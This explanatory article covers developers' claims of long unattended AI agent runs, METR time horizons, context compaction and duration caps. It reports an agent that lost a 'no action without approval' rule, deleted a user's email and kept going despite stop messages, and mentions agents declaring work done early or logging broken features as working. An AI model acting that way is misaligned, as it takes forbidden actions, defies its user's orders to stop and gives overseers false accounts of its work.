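# Vendor claims of multi-hour autonomous AI agent runs and the demand behind them

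## What an unattended agent run is, and what its length measures

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly using tools, for example to run code or send messages. Since 2024, developers of these systems have announced agents that work for hours, then for a day, then for more than a week with nobody directing them, and have sold products for such work. An *unattended run* is a stretch of agent work during which no person approves, corrects or redirects the agent. Software engineers were the first to adopt such agents, partly because code is easy to test by running it. The announcements are advertising, but they also bear on the safety question of whether a developer that chose to limit how long its agents may run could keep that limit while its competitors offered longer runs.

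### One small task, followed through the loop

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The study notes that this fits the programmer Simon Willison's definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives it tools, memory and permissions and controls when it stops.

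Suppose a programmer asks for a small repair to a web shop's order page, which shows 3 April as 4 March and causes one of the shop's automatic tests to fail. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the programmer's request into a block of text and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains a *tool call*, a short structured request to run the tests. The harness then checks its permissions. On a cautious setting, it shows the programmer the command and waits for approval. If auto-approve is on, it runs the command without asking. One test fails, so the harness adds the error message to the text and sends the whole history back to the model, because the model keeps no record of the first step.

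The second reply opens the file that handles dates. The third changes one line so the day comes before the month. The fourth runs the tests again, and they pass. The fifth is only a sentence describing the change. Because it contains no tool call, the harness stops. The repair took five model calls and four tool calls, perhaps a minute or two in all.

The loop has no fixed length. It repeats, whether for five passes or five thousand, until the agent finishes, stops to ask a question, hits a limit in the harness or is interrupted by the user. A *turn* is the work between one human message and the next stop, and a long turn isn't necessarily an unattended run. If a programmer approves forty commands during a one-hour turn, the agent has run unattended only for the stretches between approvals.

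The clock time also depends on things that have little to do with the job. The newsletter Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* relays a social-media post in which one model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished the same task in 9 seconds in one harness and 16 in another. That is a single informal trial, but the result is unsurprising. Anthropic also sells a mode of that model that produces output two and a half times as fast.

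### Four numbers for one weekend

Headlines about long runs tend to mix up four quantities that can differ widely, as an invented example shows. At six on a Friday evening, an engineer tells an agent to move a company's billing software from an old programming language to a newer one, turns on auto-approve and goes home. The agent spends an hour mapping the code, then starts forty subagents, one for each module. Each subagent works for two and a half hours. The lead agent combines their work, runs the tests and stops at midnight. The engineer opens the results at nine on Monday morning. A skilled engineer would have needed about ten hours for each module.

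| Quantity | What it counts | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | Clock time that the unattended run lasts | 6 hours |
| Task length | Time a skilled person would need for the same task | 400 hours |
| Agent-hours | Working time added up over all the agents | 106 hours |
| Time since a person last looked | Clock time from one human check to the next | 63 hours |

A press release could truthfully describe this as a six-hour run, 106 hours of agent work, or ten weeks of engineering finished overnight. These measures can also change independently. If the engineer had glanced at the log every ten minutes that evening without intervening, the run would still have lasted six unattended hours, but no more than ten minutes would have passed between looks. If the new code went live at midnight, it sent out invoices for 57 hours after the run ended, and nobody checked it during that time.

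Even the 400 hours are open to dispute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the forty modules are largely independent, the billing job is a ten-hour task done forty times. The typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

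### How METR measures task length

METR's measure of task length is the best known. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do timed attempts at most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it had to rely on researchers' estimates.

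Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

In this formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers fitted for each agent. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. So *h* is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. The number *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

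The 50% threshold makes an agent look more capable than it is if the score is read as the length of task it can reliably finish. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, an agent with a five-hour score would reach 80% only on one-hour tasks, though by the same curve it would still finish a little over a third of ten-hour ones. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

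### Why a five-hour score is not a five-hour run

In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, measured in hours of human work. METR cautions that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. It says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer steps, often writing a piece of code in one go and having less to look up. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a five-hour task in an hour and a quarter. A short task can also produce a long run, since an agent can loop all night on a problem that a person would solve in twenty minutes.

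Actual use shows the same gap. When Anthropic compared turns in its coding product with METR's five-hour figure, even the 99.9th percentile lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because METR's tests use an idealized setting with no human interaction or real-world consequences, while in practice the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. Better models may even shorten runs by doing the same work faster, and subagents may shorten them too.

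The number of human hours a task takes depends on who does it. The professionals METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor five hours could therefore take a maintainer one hour, or less than twenty minutes. A company's claim of "a week of engineering" is hard to interpret unless the company says how well the engineer knew the code.

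Equal gains in time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for the AIs than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. It also warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean every shorter task can be delegated, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

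By late 2026, much of the test had become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and METR marks estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the difficulty of measurement. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which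 summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review.

The rate of improvement is more certain than any single score. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

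### The case for a duration cap

A *duration cap* limits how long an agent may work before a person must renew its permission. The safety case for a cap is that a short run leaves less time for things to go wrong before somebody checks. If one action in a thousand introduces an error that the agent does not catch, a run of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of containing such an error, and a run of 3,000 actions has about a 95% chance. Whatever the agent builds afterwards may depend on that error. An agent may also pursue something its user never wanted because of a misread instruction, an attacker's text on a web page or a flaw in its training. Serious damage will usually take it several steps, such as finding a password, copying data and deleting the traces, so a person who checks after half an hour may catch the agent at the first step instead of discovering the damage days later. Much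 of the cap's appeal is that it does not require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong.

This argument is about the time since a person last checked on the agent, which a cap on run length controls only indirectly. An eight-hour cap would have done nothing in the billing case, where the run ended after six hours and the wait for someone to check lasted 63. A one-hour cap still lets forty subagents do forty agent-hours of work between checks. And someone who clicks "continue" without reading restarts the clock without learning what the agent has done. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues against rules that prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, saying they create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor and step in. Renewing permission every few hours is far less demanding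 than approving every action, so the objection is weaker against a cap, but people can still renew without reading.

Whether a developer would keep a voluntary cap depends largely on how much it gives up by doing so. It gives up almost nothing if agents lose their way after an hour or customers prefer to check in that often anyway, but a great deal if a competitor's agents do useful work all weekend and customers buy them for that reason. Developers' announcements are public evidence on both capability and demand, since they show what competitors offer and, because companies advertise what they expect to sell, what they think buyers want. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent does on an ordinary day, because a company can pick its best run out of many, give agent-hours or task length where readers expect run length, and leave out how often a person stepped in.

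## What developers have announced, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched an agent called Devin as "the first AI software engineer" and gave no figure for how long it could work. By November 2026 Anthropic was describing an operating system that 1,000 agents had built in about eight days. The table lists the main claims about software work between those dates. Most of the figures come from the developers. The Verge reported the 11,000-line chat application when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, and *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of the operating system.

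| Date | Developer and system | Task | Run length | Agents | Output | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition, Devin | Bug fixes, small websites, freelance jobs | None given | One | 13.86% of a sample of real software issues resolved | Any duration |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (run by Rakuten) | Reorganizing an open-source project's code | 7 hours | Not stated | Not described | Project, number of attempts, fate of the code |
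| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5-Codex | "Large, complex tasks" | More than 7 hours | Not stated | A "successful implementation" | Tasks, number of attempts |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A chat application | More than 30 hours | Not stated | About 11,000 lines | Task and output (missing from Anthropic's launch post), number of attempts |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Internal evaluation tasks | More than 24 hours | Not stated | A "successful result" | Tasks, number of attempts |
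| January 2026 | Cursor | A web browser | Close to a week | Hundreds | Over 1 million lines | Cost, human interventions |
| January 2026 | Cursor | Moving its own product to a different programming framework | Over three weeks | Not stated | 266,000 additions, 193,000 deletions | Cost, human interventions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | A C compiler | About two weeks | 16 | About 100,000 lines | Comparatively little: cost and code are public |
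| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (run by Stripe) | A change across 50 million lines of code | A day | Not stated | The finished migration | Cost, human review |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (run by Cognition) | Unnamed overnight tasks | 8 hours | Not stated | "Real progress" | Tasks, results |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | An operating system | About eight days | 1,000 | A system that runs on a laptop | Cost, size of the code, human interventions |

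### From no figure to thirty hours

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described an agent that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", which suggests long runs but can't be converted into hours. Wu presented Devin as a teammate that could either work alongside engineers or complete tasks alone for them to review. The only hard number was a test score. Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of real issues from open-source projects, against 1.96% for the best earlier system, so it still failed on about six in seven. According to *Working at the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's profile of Devin's developer, Cognition, the company had bet from its founding on agents that run in the cloud for hours at a time, but the models weren't good enough for the first year.

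The first figure in hours came with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* cites a refactor (a reorganization of code that leaves its behavior unchanged) that the Japanese internet company Rakuten ran for 7 hours without intervention. Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji gives the time as "nearly seven hours" in a testimonial on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4* product page. This was a single run on an unnamed project, and neither Kaji nor Anthropic explained whether anyone used the resulting code.

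OpenAI matched that number in September. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the company said it had seen GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent, work independently for more than 7 hours during testing. That figure describes only the longest runs. In use by OpenAI's own employees, the model generated 93.7% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than GPT-5 on the lightest tenth of requests, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the heaviest tenth.

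Later that month, Anthropic raised the figure to more than 30 hours. Its own evidence, in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, is one sentence reporting that the company "observed it maintaining focus" for that long on complex, multi-step tasks. Maintaining focus is a looser standard than finishing a job. If the 30 hours went into the 11,000-line chat application, the agent averaged about six finished lines a minute. Models write text far faster than that, so most of the time presumably went into testing, rewriting and waiting for programs to run, though Anthropic gave no breakdown.

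In November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the model's longest runs in internal evaluations lasted more than 24 hours. It was the first model OpenAI trained to keep working by using compaction, which replaces a long session history with a shorter summary. The post includes a video of the agent refactoring OpenAI's own Codex software, but OpenAI trimmed and sped up the footage, so it doesn't show how long the run took. OpenAI recommended a "medium" effort setting for most tasks, although it used the highest setting for the model's benchmark scores.

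These numbers probably don't form a series, because each was the longest run that someone chose to mention, on a different task and in a different harness. Going from 7 hours in May to 30 in September would mean doubling roughly every two months. But METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and Anthropic itself said its new models handle tasks twice as complex every six months, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own*. OpenAI's figure for November was also lower than Anthropic's for September.

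### From one agent to hundreds

In January 2026, the claimed length of runs rose from about a day to a week or more, and the claims began to involve large teams of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described several experiments at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In the best known, hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. In another, agents spent more than three weeks moving part of Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another.

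Lin's account was more candid than the launch posts of 2025. Lin wrote that the three-week migration had passed automated checks but still needed "careful review", and that agents occasionally ran for "far too long". The work that Cursor had merged into its product was much more modest, a long-running agent's rewrite of a video-rendering feature that made it 25 times faster. Lin didn't say how long the rewrite took. Fortune (2026) called the browser project buggy, incomplete and expensive, and judged that such systems were not ready for production.

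Cursor's harness divided the week-long browser project into cycles, so no single agent worked on it for the whole week. At the end of each cycle, a separate agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle began afresh. Lin reported that the system still needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal. For supervision, the run length is a week if nobody stepped in, but that isn't evidence that one agent could sustain a line of thought for seven days.

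The number of agents is also uncertain. Lin wrote of "hundreds" running at once, but *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), based on an interview with Lin about a week later, has "thousands of parallel agents" in its title. Any estimate of agent-hours could therefore be off by a factor of ten. Lin gave no cost in dollars, only "trillions of tokens". For scale, Anthropic's November 2026 price list charges 20 cents per million tokens for the cheapest kind of input to its top public model, or $200,000 per trillion. Cursor preferred OpenAI's models for these runs, so its actual bill may have been quite different.

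Anthropic followed with a comparable project in February, when its researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents to write a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini reported that the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks for just under $20,000. The work was split across nearly 2,000 separate sessions, so no single agent ran for the full two weeks. This is one of the better-documented claims because outsiders could inspect the code and weigh it against a stated cost.

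According to Deutscher, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build the November 2026 operating system, and the model started 1,000 agents that finished in about eight days. The system runs on a laptop, has network access and includes a sidebar for talking to Claude. Deutscher doesn't report how much existing code the agents could draw on, or how often the engineer checked on them or redirected them. Because the engineer may have stepped in along the way, eight days is only an upper limit on how long the agents ran unattended.

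Cursor had already claimed a run of more than three weeks in January, so eight days was not a record. The growth over 2026 was in the number of agents, and a bigger team may well make a run shorter. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that a team of 1,000 then reproduced it in 28.7 hours with a newer model and some earlier results to start from. A developer under a duration cap could therefore recover some of the lost work by running more agents for less time, at least on projects that divide easily.

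### Research runs

Developers also report run times for scientific work, usually to show how quickly an agent reached a result. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The cost of nearly $1,700 an hour suggests that many agents worked in parallel, but doesn't prove it, because resending a long history at every step is also expensive. The model also worked with a researcher, so the 60 hours shouldn't be assumed to be unattended.

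The same doubt applies to a biological search that Anthropic announced in September. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on related systems at the University of Copenhagen and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the 21 hours would still accurately measure computing time but would exclude the human work of deciding where to look.

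Anthropic was more explicit about human involvement in a genomics project it described in June. Claude Mythos 5 spent over a week on the project, and Anthropic called its work "largely autonomous", with "only high-level human input". It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine learning model to recognize cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. The trained model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. This is probably the best evidence in these announcements of a multi-day project outside software. But "largely" doesn't specify how often the scientists stepped in, so the longest stretch the agent worked without them is unclear.

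The largest run was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about these equations. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute where the method came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute leaves it unclear how much of the discovery took place within the 88 hours.

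Multiplying the number of agents by the clock time gives an upper bound on agent-hours:

$$10{,}000 \text{ agents} \times 88 \text{ hours} = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours}$$

That is a little over 100 years of continuous work. The same calculation gives much smaller figures for the other large runs for which both numbers are available.

| Run | Agents | Clock time | Most agent-hours possible |
|---|---|---|---|
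| C compiler | 16 | About 14 days | About 5,400 |
| Enzyme search | About 950 | 21 hours | About 20,000 |
| Operating system | 1,000 | About 8 days | About 192,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 880,000 |

These totals are upper limits, reached only if every agent started in the first minute and worked until the last. If the Navier–Stokes agents were active a quarter of the time on average, the total was 220,000 agent-hours. Even active agents may accomplish little. In one of Cursor's early designs, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. A supervisor who checked the Navier–Stokes run every 24 hours would have checked it three times before it ended, with up to 240,000 agent-hours of new activity to review each time.

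### Customers' accounts

Customers supplied evidence from the beginning. The seven-hour figure of May 2025 came from Rakuten, but the headline numbers for the rest of that year came from the developers' own testing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied much more on what companies had done with the model. It gave no maximum run length, saying only that the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude. It cited the example of Stripe, a payments company, where Fable 5 had made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand.

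The Stripe example is mostly a claim about how long the task would have taken people, which was an estimated two months for a team. The agent's run lasted no more than a day, no longer than OpenAI had reported the previous November, but it replaced more human work. The two-month estimate is more useful to a buyer than the run time, though it may also be less reliable, because no team did the same migration for comparison.

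A month later, Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, described telling the agent at bedtime, "don't stop until I wake up", and finding that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. Alberti had not seen that before. Eight hours is much shorter than the 30 that Anthropic had reported nine months earlier, but a buyer might reasonably give it more weight, because Alberti was describing ordinary work and the same thing had happened on more than one night. Cognition also applies a stricter test than run length. It has its best engineers try each new model on a day of real work and asks whether they would keep the code.

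Alberti said that before Fable 5, agents could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour", which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier announcements. Anthropic published the remark on its own site, but it had already announced runs of seven hours in May 2025 and more than 30 hours that September. A testimonial in the September announcement praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for "enabling Devin to run longer", referring to Cognition's own agent.

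Rakuten's account changed in a similar way. In 2025 Kaji said that the run of nearly seven hours had amazed the team. Anthropic wrote in the Rakuten installment of its *Working at the frontier* that before Fable 5, setting an agent loose on a multi-hour task without oversight "was always a gamble". Kaji explained that an agent that chose the wrong direction at the first step could lose a great deal of time finding its way back, or never reach the goal. According to the installment, Fable 5 caught its own mistakes before Kaji pointed them out at two or three in the morning.

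The earlier claims may still have been honest. Even if long runs were a gamble, some would have succeeded, and Rakuten's seven-hour run could have been one of them. Alberti may also have meant an hour of work good enough to keep, which is a higher bar than 30 hours of "maintaining focus". There is also a commercial reason for the change of tone, since a company launching a model benefits if customers remember the previous one as limited. Praise for Fable 5 calls for the same caution, because Cognition sells a product that runs on Claude and Rakuten builds its agents with Claude. The admissions about older models are more credible than the praise because they undercut Anthropic's own earlier claims. They suggest that typical dependable runs in 2025 were far shorter than the advertised ones.

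### "We observed" and "you can expect"

In their 2025 launch announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the number of attempts behind its long runs or the share that succeeded. Buyers need both figures to judge whether such runs are typical. A company can truthfully report a 30-hour run that happened once, but customers can expect 30 hours only if most attempts last that long and end well. If one attempt in twenty does, a developer that makes fifty attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, while a customer who tries once has a 5% chance.

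At first, both companies distinguished the longest runs they had observed from their general claims about the models. Anthropic reported the 7-hour run but described Claude Opus 4 in general as able to work for "several hours". OpenAI's general claim for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was "hours at a time", and it presented the 24-hour runs as something it had observed. But Axios turned Anthropic's 30-hour observation into the statement that the model "can work for 30 hours or more on its own", and a customer quoted in Anthropic's own announcement wrote that it "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding". OpenAI also blurred the distinction in its November post by adding, right after the 24-hour observation, that the model "will" keep iterating and "ultimately deliver a successful result", without saying how often.

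With Fable 5, Anthropic extended its general claims to runs lasting days. In its customer material, *Working with Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a model that "holds context across hours or days", and *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes one that applies a user's instructions to tasks "that take days to complete". The published evidence for such runs was much more limited than this wording suggested. It included the genomics project, in which people had some input, but Cognition's and Rakuten's accounts covered single nights. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November model, first says without citing evidence that the model "takes on ambiguous problems for days". Further down, it cites Anthropic's own testing for the finding that the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents".

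Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for everyday coding and office work and reserves Fable for the hardest technical jobs. The company says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models "helped our engineers complete" software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. That wording describes assistance and leaves open how much of the work was unattended.

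"Days-long" can describe how long a task would take a person or how long the agent runs. In May 2025, Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4 as completing "days-long engineering tasks". A year later, it advertised Fable 5 for "days-long, complex, and asynchronous tasks previous models couldn't sustain". The two descriptions are compatible if the first meant days of human work and the second meant days of running time, but Anthropic didn't define the phrase in either place. An agent working at four times human speed would finish three eight-hour days of an engineer's work in six hours. A run that lasted three days by the clock would be twelve times as long.

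## How an agent is kept working for hours or days

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a job that lasts for days produces far more. The harness resends the history at every step, so each file the agent opens and each test log it receives takes up space in the window for the rest of the session. Anthropic now sells models with million-token windows, but an agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step would fill one in 200 steps.

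*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that an agent's reasoning usually gets worse well before its context window is full, because the model has to pick out what matters from a long history that is mostly irrelevant. By that point, the user's original request may be far back in the history, before old error messages and files the agent no longer needs.

### Compaction

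The usual remedy is compaction. When the session's token count crosses a threshold, the harness has a model summarize the history, replaces the history with the summary and lets the agent continue. AWS's *Compaction*, a manual page for Amazon's cloud service, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for Claude. OpenAI's sample code uses 200,000, and UK AISI's *Compaction*, which documents testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a default of 90% of the context window.

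After a compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, reloads the project's main instruction file in full. It also rereads up to five files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location. Instructions that apply to a single folder are summarized with everything else, so they can be lost until the agent next opens a file in that folder.

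Suppose an agent is moving a large program to a new language and generates 5 million tokens of history along the way. Its harness compacts at 200,000 tokens, and each compaction leaves 20,000 tokens in the window, made up of standing instructions, the summary and the latest messages. The first compaction comes after 200,000 tokens. From then on there is room for 180,000 new tokens each time, so the number of compactions is

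$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{5{,}000{,}000 - 200{,}000}{200{,}000 - 20{,}000} \right\rfloor = 27$$

The agent's context window never holds more than 4% of the job's history. An instruction typed at the start survives only if 27 summaries in a row keep it. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the instruction has a 58% chance of lasting to the end. A larger window improves those odds but gives the model much more to read. This example assumes 5,000 new tokens per step.

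| | Compaction at 200,000 tokens | Compaction at 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions during the job | 27 | 5 |
| Chance that an early instruction survives | 58% | 90% |
| Text the model reads over all steps | About 110 million tokens | About 440 million tokens |

Reports of real sessions can be hard to compare with this example. According to VentureBeat, the e-commerce company Triple Whale said its agent got through 5 million tokens and 150 tool calls without losing accuracy. If the 5 million tokens include the history resent at every step, the average context was only about 33,000 tokens, and the session may barely have needed compaction.

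### What the summaries lose

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action without approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had followed the same instruction for weeks in a small test inbox. But Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's account, quoted by Willison, the summary lost the instruction. The agent began deleting email and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. The lost instruction doesn't explain why it continued, because those messages arrived after compaction.

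Researchers have since reproduced this kind of loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether agents still obey "side constraints", or rules about how to do a task, after a compaction. In its leading example, a user asks the agent to suggest what to delete, but the summary describes the task as deleting promotional email, and the agent deletes ten messages without approval. The paper proposes extracting such rules and storing them separately from the summary.

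*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed test scores for models with million-token windows. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread code from disk, but a rule typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. A developer who looked only at test scores could conclude that compaction was harmless while it was removing the rules that make an unattended run safe.

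A supervisor also can't find the gap by reading the summary, because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, the errors don't show without the original history. OpenAI's developer service makes inspection even harder by encrypting the compacted material it returns. However, according to a passage from OpenAI's documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, all earlier user messages are kept word for word, which should protect a rule like Yue's. The company's current guide is vaguer and says only that the new window can include retained items.

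### Training a model to work from summaries

A harness can add compaction to almost any model by asking it to summarize the session, as it would any other document, and then continue from the summary. UK AISI's software also lets a different model write the summary. OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model behind its 24-hour runs, is different because its training included work across several context windows. Willison noted that this claim confused many programmers because Claude Code already summarized long sessions automatically.

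OpenAI gave no details of the training in its announcement, but *CompactionRL* (2026) shows one way to do it. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns rewards. When a practice session nears the context limit, the model writes a summary and continues from that summary plus the last few steps. The reward for the final result also counts toward the earlier segments of the session, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish the task. A general instruction to "summarize this conversation" may not produce such summaries.

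Training of this kind can go badly wrong. *FoldAct* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which poor summaries omit something important, the model earns less reward, and the resulting update makes its next summaries worse. One of the paper's remedies is a penalty based on

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h_{0:t})\big)$$

Here *π* gives the probability of each possible next output, *s* is the shortened context and *h* is the full history. The penalty is zero when the model would act the same way given either *s* or *h*, and grows as its choices under the two diverge.

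It is unclear how much OpenAI's training helped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on a standard set of software repairs, against 73.7% for its predecessor, but OpenAI ran the newer model at a higher effort setting. The gain could come from better summaries, extra reasoning or other improvements in the model.

### Notes and fresh starts

When Cognition rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model rushed to finish when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. These estimates were inaccurate, so an agent can cut a job short while it still has plenty of space. The model also took many notes.

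Anthropic found the same rushing in Sonnet 4.5 and called it "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't stop it, because the same agent continued on a shortened history. Anthropic's engineers instead cleared the context window and started a fresh agent, which picked up the job from a handoff file. Anthropic had credited Sonnet 4.5 with more than 30 hours of sustained focus, so a run of that length probably depended a lot on the harness.

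The handoff needs to contain everything the next agent must know. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a design that Anthropic published in November 2025. A first agent turns a short request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also sets up a progress file and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. Later agents read these files and work through the list. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the design was a response to agents that forgot earlier sessions and then left features unfinished, repeated work or declared the project complete too early.

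Notes fail when they are incomplete or wrong. If an agent records a broken feature as working, the next agent has little reason to check it and may build on the mistake for hours. Taking more notes doesn't necessarily help, because the agent writing them has to guess what a later one will need.

### Tests and goals

A long run also needs a rule for when to stop, because an agent that judges its own work may stop too soon. In a code migration, for example, the harness can send the agent back to work until the whole program compiles and every test passes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends such criteria because the agent then doesn't have to decide what is "good enough".

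Anthropic and OpenAI have both built this idea into a command called /goal. In Anthropic's version, the user types a condition, and a second, usually smaller model checks it each time the agent stops. If that model decides the condition hasn't been met, the harness starts another turn and gives the agent the reason as guidance. The loop ends when the second model judges the condition met or impossible, though some errors also end or pause it. The command doesn't change the agent's permissions, so the run can still stop to ask for approval unless the user has turned on auto-approve.

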